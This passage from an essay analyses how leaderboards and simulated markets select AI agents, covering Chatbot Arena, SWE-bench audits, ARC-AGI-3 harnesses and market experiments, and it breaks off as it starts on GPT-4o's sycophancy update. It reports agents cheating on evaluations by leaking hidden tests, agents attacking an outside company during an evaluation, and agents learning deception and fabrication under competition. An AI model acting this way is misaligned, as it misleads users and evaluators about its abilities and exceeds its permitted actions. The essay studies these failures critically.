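A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for grading them, and a leaderboard ranks models or whole agents by their results. Customers often can't tell why an agent uses one model rather than another, but they can look up its score. Scores and rankings are measurable proxies for what a buyer wants, such as code that works and that colleagues can maintain. A company can read a leaderboard in a minute, whereas trying ten coding agents on real work could take weeks.

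Users rely on leaderboards to judge how helpful a model is, and companies use them in advertising, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by scores on that leaderboard.

Near the end of a model's development, developers usually have several versions, each better at different tasks. A clear lead on a leaderboard can also decide which one they release, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Developers therefore select on the proxy before any customer has seen the product.

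### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. The more familiar version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the true quality of agents varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck in testing adds variation of 10 points. The best estimate of an agent's true lead over the average is its lead on the leaderboard multiplied by

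variance of quality / variance of scores = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

An agent that scores 30 points above average is then probably about 24 points better. Suppose developers start tuning their agents to the test, some much more than others, and this adds another 20 points of variation unrelated to quality. The fraction falls to 400/900, or 0.44, and an agent with the same 30-point lead is probably only about 13 points better.

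The calculation assumes that all three quantities are normally distributed and that tuning is unrelated to quality. If the best developers also tuned the hardest, the leaderboard would still rank agents in roughly the right order, but it would exaggerate the gaps between them.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, asks visitors to type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into points. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one 15 points ahead should win about 52%.

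In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard for an "experimental chat version". That version, which Meta had optimised for conversation, ranked second, but Tech Edition (2025) pointed out that it was not the one developers could download.

The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, which showed that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena also said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

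Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". The ranking still misled anyone who used it to choose a model, because customers received a different variant from the one ranked. In Lewontin's terms, the variant they received had not inherited the traits that voters selected.

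### The best of ten equal variants

Singh and colleagues published their study of the leaderboard later the same month. They analysed about two million contests between 243 models and found that some companies had privately tested many variants and published only the scores they liked. Meta had at least 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

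Publishing only the best score raises it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical models, each with a standard error of 10 points. The chance that any one of them scores less than 15 points above its true level is 93%. The chance that all ten do is 0.93¹⁰, or about 50%, so half the time the best score is at least 15 points too high. The average excess is about the same:

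| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 15-point advantage is small in a contest between two models, but it can move a model several places in a ranking. In the late November 2026 leaderboard from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), the top model has 1527 points and the tenth has 1501. An extra 15 points would lift the tenth model to third place. The top two scores, 1527 ± 10 and 1520 ± 5, are too close to separate.

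Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise.

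LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The researchers' simulations gave gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one case and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena points out that these gains depend on how much the researchers chose to make the simulated variants differ. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

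A standard error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes. If the winning variant collects 1,200 new votes, its average excess falls from 15 points to about 8, and after 3,600 new votes it is about 4. However, a company announces its score at launch, when the excess is largest. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

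Variants usually differ, so testing several also helps a developer find the one that voters like best, which LMArena considers a benefit. If the true scores of ten variants varied as much as the luck in testing them, the top scorer would be about 22 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real. But even the real half would only show that the variant pleases Arena's voters more, which may be partly due to length or emoticons. The difference between pleasing voters and serving users matters more because developers also train models directly on user ratings.

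The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says any developer may test as many variants as it has room for, and that it published its testing policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew about the option. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they are not neutral, although Cohere's experience as a competitor also led them to investigate.

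### How two coding benchmarks failed

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, scores agents with tests rather than votes. It gives an agent a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent writes a code change without seeing the tests, and passes if the changed program passes all of them. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove unfair problems and published 500 of the remaining ones as SWE-bench Verified. This set became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

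In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention.

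The audit found about 82 faulty problems, 16.4% of the full set. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The top score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, leaving little room for legitimate improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had gained in those six months. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't mention. The model's reasoning included information about the parameter memorized from the project's release notes.

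To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, including one each from Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or exact wording from some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as harder and more resistant to contamination by training data. OpenAI retracted that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers who independently reviewed the suspect tasks counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

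The top score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so without cheating, because some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark.

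### Faulty tests and gaming

A test that rejects correct code is the benchmark maker's mistake, and it can lower every agent's score. Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports an example of gaming on SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Rewriting the tests would not have prevented the copying, but hiding the histories might have.

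Exposure to the problems during training is harder to classify. Developers train models on public code, which includes the original fixes, and may not have intended to prepare for the test. But when a test is faulty, models that have already seen the problems gain an advantage.

Suppose two agents each solve 80% of the sound problems in SWE-bench Verified, and one of them has also seen the fixes for 30 of the 82 faulty ones. If that agent passes those 30 and neither agent passes any other faulty problem, it scores 72.9% and its rival 66.9%. A customer with new code would notice no difference between them, but customers who choose by the leaderboard would pick the agent that had seen the fixes.

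### One model with two scores

Leaderboards often list only a model's name, although a score also depends on the harness. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified with a different set-up from OpenAI's and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter calls OpenAI's choice of set-up gaming, but allows that one could perhaps justify it.

A larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

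ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model decide what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. With effort set to "high" in both, the model scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the Provider Adapter run cost less than half as much.

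OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long game. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

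Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between models, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Someone who buys OpenAI's finished product will probably get performance closer to the Provider Adapter score. A start-up that puts the model in its own harness can't count on 99.9% unless it uses the same features.

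The Standard harness can't show how well a model works with the other parts of its product, just as testing hens in single cages couldn't show breeders how well they would live together. If customers choose by the Provider Adapter score, the model and its harness succeed or fail together, which favors companies that develop both. OpenAI's launch page advertised the 99.9% score.

ARC Prize said it would report both scores from then on. By late November, its *Results* listed five models from three companies above 97%. Once all the leading products score that high, customers can no longer use the test to choose between them.

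### Agents that look for the answers

Besides developers, agents themselves can game a test while taking it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

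| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, and anything beyond 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure. METR also thinks that the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in a customer's product.

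In August, METR reported on a more serious case in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked an outside company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

A model that finds a benchmark's hidden answers can bring the whole product customers by raising its score, so it is not a free-riding component. Selection between products would spread it, as it would spread a component that makes cancelling a subscription confusing. Customers would then get a less useful product than the score led them to expect.

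### Audits and customers' own tests

The coding benchmarks also show that people find these faults and act on them. OpenAI audited tests on which its own models scored well, published its findings and admitted that its earlier advice about SWE-bench Pro had been wrong. It says AI agents now make such audits much easier because they can run tests, read code and examine failed attempts on a large scale.

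But correction takes time. SWE-bench Verified was in use for about 18 months before OpenAI rejected it, and SWE-bench Pro for about ten. A coding agent goes through several releases in that time, and a company can keep the customers it won with an inflated score.

Secret tasks are harder to train on. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately and reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also can't check a hidden test for faults like those in SWE-bench. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluation and includes Chatbot Arena as an example because part of its process is also hidden.

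Outside evaluators may also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval because METR had seen confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Customers can avoid many of these problems by testing agents on their own work, which developers can't see in advance. The Decoder gave the same advice after the Llama 4 affair. But a reliable comparison can take many tasks. If one agent succeeds on 80% of a company's tasks and another on 70%, the company needs about 150 tasks per agent before the difference equals two standard errors. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce that number. A large firm can afford this, especially if it already has tests for its own code, but most individual users can't.

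### More code than finished software

A company that tests agents on its own work still has to decide what to count, and more changes to code don't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the difference in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

The economists matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They compared how the two developers' activity changed. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

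The increase was much smaller for finished software. These are the combined effects of all three kinds of tool:

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. In a simple case with one stage and equal weight on both inputs, that figure gives

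output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people also do more of the remaining work.

The economists also looked at four marketplaces, including the app stores of Apple and Google. The number of new apps had grown in all four, though only slightly in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them, and more of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may need time to discover them. The economists can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

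Given this gap, a customer who chose an agent by the amount of code it produced would be relying on another poor proxy. The results don't show that coding agents fail their users, since a 30% increase in releases is a considerable gain and the study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use. The gap also doesn't prove that anyone gamed a benchmark, because human review would limit releases even if every coding test were perfect.

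If review is the bottleneck, an agent that wrote less code but made each change easier to check might lead to more releases than a faster one. SWE-bench wouldn't measure that advantage, because it only checks whether the code passes the tests.

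## Simulated markets of language-model agents

Prices, models, harnesses and customers' habits all change at once in the market for real agent products, so it is hard to tell what made a product better or worse. Researchers have therefore built small artificial markets in which language models play the sellers and often the buyers too. The researchers decide what earns money and record how the sellers' behaviour changes. These markets leave out much of what happens in real ones, but they can isolate the effect of a single payment rule.

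### Twenty agents paid to do arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market in which only selection could reward one way of behaving over another. Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer.

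Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer but let them write as much as they liked. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged them 1 unit for each token written. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", without saying what the changes should achieve.

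The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan to do what the market rewarded. Some did so by chance, like the travellers in Alchian's example who happened to take the right road.

Repeated rewriting could also change behaviour without any selection, for instance if Claude tends to add detail whenever it rewrites a prompt. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran each condition ten times:

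| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Answers became longer and more accurate in the neutral condition, though neither change was statistically significant, so rewriting may account for part of the improvement under fines. However, final accuracy was significantly higher under fines than in the neutral runs, even though the neutral runs had more rewriting (2 replacements per round, compared with 0.74 under fines). The charge for tokens reduced both accuracy and length to significantly below the neutral level. Of these effects, only the longer answers under fines could be due to rewriting alone.

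The prompts that survived under fines included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud", while those that survived under the token charge included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Pilgrim and colleagues also traced every agent back to one of the 20 founders. On average, descendants of 6.7 founders survived to the last round in the neutral runs, 5.1 under fines, and 1.3 under the token charge. In eight of the ten token-charge runs, the whole final population came from a single founder. The neutral runs replaced agents at the same rate, so turnover doesn't explain the difference.

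### What each market paid for

If an agent answers correctly with probability a, its expected profit per round in the market with fines is

100 − 500 × (1 − a)

It breaks even at 80% accuracy. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it loses 215 units per round and runs out of money in the fifth round. At 94%, it earns 70 units per round.

In the other market, profit per round is

100 − tokens written

An agent breaks even at 100 tokens, whatever it answers. At the initial average of 309 tokens it loses 209 units per round, so the average agent's losses were about the same in the two markets at the start. But an agent that guesses in 60 tokens earns 40 units, while one that works out the right answer in 400 tokens loses 300. In the last round, the average agent wrote 160 tokens and was still losing 60 units.

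Nobody in this market checks the answers. A customer who got wrong sums nine times out of ten would normally stop paying, so we can't infer from the collapse in accuracy what real buyers would tolerate. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents seem less likely to succeed where someone checks the work, but they note that some tasks can't be checked and that nobody checks some others.

Checking might not be enough, however. Suppose customers paid 100 units for correct answers and nothing for wrong ones, while agents still paid for their tokens. A careful agent like the average one at the end of the market with fines would earn 94 and spend 443, a loss of 349 per round. A careless agent like the average one at the end of the token market would earn 10 and spend 160, a loss of 150. The careless agent would still last longer. At a price P for each correct answer, the careful agent does better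 only if

0.94P − 443 > 0.10P − 160

which means that P must be above about 337. To make a profit, the careful agent needs about 471. Customers who check the answers therefore also have to pay enough for the correct ones to cover the cost of careful work. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens, but they have not yet done so.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was correlated with token use, which the market charged for. Correlated traits change together under selection because they share a cause, as when Muir selected beetles for surviving on little food and got fast-growing cannibals. In the arithmetic market, the shared cause was writing out the steps, which uses more tokens but makes a model more reliable at multiplying large numbers. The researchers had switched off the separate reasoning mode in which the model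 could have done this beforehand. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral runs as in the two markets, so selection didn't create it.

The Price equation shows how a charge on one trait changes the other. If each extra token reduces the number of copies an agent leaves by s, then

Cov(copies, accuracy) = −s × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

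Accuracy has no direct effect on how many copies an agent leaves. But accurate agents write more tokens, so the covariance on the right is positive, the whole expression is negative, and average accuracy falls.

This differs a little from Goodhart's law, because nobody used token counts to measure quality. The charge for tokens was a cost, as it is for most companies that run language models.

Different components might have broken the link. The agents' only tool was for submitting answers. If they had also had a calculator, their answers could have been both short and correct, and the same charge would probably have favored prompts that told them to use it. The side effects of a price therefore depend on how the product works inside, which customers can't see. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a link they already knew about, and they expect others to be harder to predict.

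The experiment can't show whether competition aligns components with one another, because only the prompt varied and each prompt survived or disappeared with its agent. The within-product term of the Price equation was therefore zero, and no component could free-ride on the others. In the token market, selection between whole products worked as well as it could and still favored agents that were useless to anyone who needed the answers.

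Pilgrim and colleagues present this as a concrete example for the debate over Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will favor selfish AI, although none of their agents pursued an interest of its own. They tested one model on one kind of problem and adjusted some settings in a pilot, so little can be inferred about commercial agents from the speed of the change.

### Training on an audience's approval

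A developer can also use customers' reactions to change a model's weights. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

The model wrote two versions of a text for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains it to write more like the version that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Neither method checks whether the winning text is true.

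Afterwards, the trained and untrained models wrote about 1,024 new items for each task. The simulated audience compared their texts, and GPT-4o looked for false or harmful content. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure is how far the trained model's share of head-to-head choices exceeded 50%, so it isn't an increase in sales in the usual sense. It also comes from rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback. The election figures in the abstract mix results from different models as well. The table below pairs each gain with the harm from the same model, trained with text feedback:

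| Task | Model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The strongest result was in Qwen's social-media posts, where falsehoods nearly tripled. In one case, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require more false claims.

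In the sales task, the increases amount to three or four extra misleading pitches among 1,024. Even that is doubtful for Llama, because El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs 2.54% of pitches were misleading both before and after training.

They also counted populist language as a harm. It rose from 27% to 30% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23% to 25% of Llama's. But a populist statement isn't necessarily false, and some voters may want to hear it.

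El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, by 18% and 19% on average relative to the untrained models. False claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increases in misleading sales pitches and populism are therefore the more reliable effects.

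Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as the simulated audience. This suggests that simulated approval predicts human approval reasonably well, at least for sales.

However, the human readers had the same limited information as the simulated ones. The trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the original listing didn't mention the material. Nobody in the experiment received the case, so nobody could complain or leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might reduce the problem by punishing such invented details.

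### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents adapt to competition by themselves. Two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and received only the bidders' statements. A separate copy of GPT-4o compared those statements with private descriptions of what the bidders could really do.

In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can honestly meet both conditions.

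After a session of five rounds, an agent reviewed what both sides had said and who had won. It then wrote down why it had won or lost and revised its own instructions. Each agent did this only once. These are the results for agents whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Contracts won, before and after revision | Turns containing a falsehood, before and after |
|---|---|---|
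| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

Agents had made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything. Self-revision made them more deceptive and far more successful, but deception was already common, although Ying and colleagues describe it as emerging through self-revision.

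Before revision, the first bidder won at most 10% of these contests and the second at most 4%. The client apparently rejected both bids most of the time, although its instructions asked it to name a winner. Part of the later gain may therefore come from learning to write an acceptable bid at all.

In a smaller test with three of the models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues gave the agents advice before they revised their instructions. One version encouraged deception, while another told the agents not to lie, because "being caught will ruin your reputation", and to win by being the best option.

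Gemini won every contest after the honest advice. Falsehoods appeared in about 40% of turns, roughly half the rate that Gemini and Qwen reached when they revised without advice. But the number of false claims per session rose from about 3.7 without advice to more than 5 for Gemini and Kimi, almost as many as Kimi made after advice to deceive (5.5). Ying and colleagues interpret the rise as the extra rhetorical effort that honest agents need. However, they define the measure as a count of false claims, so the agents made more false claims, concentrated in fewer turns.

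The instructions in this test also conflicted, because the agents' original prompt allowed them to misrepresent their abilities while the later advice told them not to lie. The warning about reputation was empty, since the simulation kept no record of who had lied. The test shows only that one piece of advice had limited effect, not that honest bidders lose.

Ying and colleagues then tried strategies developed in one scenario on nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every contest with their deceptive strategies. Qwen's honest strategy won 67%, far more than the 11% to 22% that agents won without revision. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new situations than honesty does. We'd expect this when agents can make promises without penalty, because a deceptive agent can then promise to meet any deadline, while an honest one can offer only what it can do.

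The simulation ends when the client chooses. If the client paid only for a shop delivered within 14 days, the junior developer would earn nothing from the false promise. Two human experts agreed with the simulated client's choices 96% of the time, so a human client with the same information would probably be fooled too. But most real clients find out later whether they got what they paid for, and Ying and colleagues list the lack of long-term reputation as a limitation of their study.

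### Selection, training and self-revision

The three experiments all reward winning, but they change agents by different routes:

| Experiment | What changes | What the agent knows about winning |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Which prompts get copied | Nothing |
| El and Zou | The model's weights | Only what training has built into them |
| Ying and colleagues | The agent's own instructions | The results of its earlier bids |

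These differences affect which remedies could work. A threat to punish lying might influence an agent that revises its own instructions, because the agent can take the threat into account. The arithmetic agents knew nothing about the market, so a threat could not have influenced them, but a penalty would still have removed the prompts that incurred it. Under audience training, the developer can add a fact check to the score.

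Speed and reach also differ. Selection in the token market needed almost 50 bankruptcies per run, while Ying's agents changed after one session. A revised prompt affects only the agent that has it and any copies, but a change to the weights affects every product that runs the retrained model.

A real company can use all three at once by comparing prompts, training on user ratings and letting agents keep notes on what worked. I found no experiment that combines them, so we don't know whether one would correct or worsen the effects of another.

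### Buyers who rate sellers and complain

The results change considerably when buyers can punish a seller after the sale. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Agents remembered earlier rounds, and buyers rated each purchase. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by selling a low-quality one as high-quality. A deceived buyer lost $4.

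On average, about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were counterfeit, so most sales were honest even though lying paid better. Ratings may have been the reason, or GPT-4o may be fairly honest anyway. The study had no market without ratings, so it can't separate the two explanations. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every answer included a plan to exploit the final round, after which a bad rating would no longer matter.

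In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, called a warrant. For $1, a buyer could challenge the claim and receive the deposit if it was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a lying seller who posts a warrant expects to earn

6 − 8p

This is less than the honest $4 when p exceeds one quarter. With warrants, counterfeit sales fell to 14 of 462, or 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

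Each condition had only five runs, and the number of counterfeits varied widely. The number also fell to between 7 and 10 without any warrants when sellers could message each other and received news of financial trouble, a reduction as large as the one with warrants. When the news was of a price war, adding warrants made little further difference (8.0 counterfeits with warrants, 9.8 without).

There is also some evidence from human buyers. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, 2025) ran about 5,000 rounds of sales with 250 people. Lei and colleagues, who took the idea of warrants from this research, report that the sellers were language models. They say the models advertised deceptively when ratings were the only check on them, and that warrants reduced the deception.

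Warrants require someone to establish whether a claim was true. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a platform that can't establish this and has only complaints, some of them mistaken, as evidence. Four models wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, they fabricated at rates of 63% to 80% despite instructions to be honest.

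The same models made poor buyers. When choosing between an honest listing and one with invented features, each of the four preferred the latter at least 80% of the time. A capable buyer evidently has little advantage if it can see only the listing.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1. If more than 7.5% of buyers complain, the seller loses

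c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where c sets the overall severity. The allowance of 7.5% protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The penalty increases with reputation because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so a given number of complaints about one is a sign of more undetected lies. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c and one with no reputation loses 0.10c. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

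The penalty moved buyers away from dishonest sellers but hardly changed what those sellers wrote on its own. They fabricated much less only when the software also added a short note after each drop in reputation, telling them to reconsider what might have reduced their sales. Sellers without memory went back to fabricating once their reputation recovered, while Llama's fabrication rate with memory settled at about 20%. A generic note at the same moments had no effect.

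An agent can therefore lose customers without connecting the loss to its own behaviour. In a commercial product, the harness could make that connection for it, or the developer could retrain or replace the part at fault. If nobody does, falling sales can still protect buyers, as long as misled customers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. That seems plausible for a watch case made of the wrong material, but the first complaint about a security flaw in agent-written code might come a year later.

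### Suppliers with different biases

Users may also be able to protect themselves by consulting several suppliers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) examines in theory when this would work even if no supplier shares the user's goals. Suppose an answer that recommends cloud storage is worth u to the user. Supplier A gains an extra b from the recommendation, so it values the answer at u + b. Supplier B sells hardware and values it at u − b. The average of the suppliers' values is u, the same as the user's.

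A user who deals with several misaligned models can do as well as with a single aligned one if some weighted average of the suppliers' goals comes close to the user's. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis to many users with different goals, and compares suppliers that can adapt their model to each user with suppliers that must offer everyone the same one.

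The condition fails if all suppliers are biased in the same direction. If A values the answer at u + b and B at u + 2b, every weighted average of the two still includes a bias of at least b. In the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, every agent gains by writing less, whatever the customer needs. Suppliers who charge by the token all gain by writing more. Real models also share biases, such as the preferences for certain tools that Blankenstein and colleagues found.

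## Products that users choose and that harm them

Buyers in the simulated markets often accepted claims they couldn't check. People who ask a real chatbot for personal advice are in a similar position, because they rarely learn whether different advice would have served them better. But they know immediately whether an answer pleased them. If they rate and choose products on that basis, competition will reward sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

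### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

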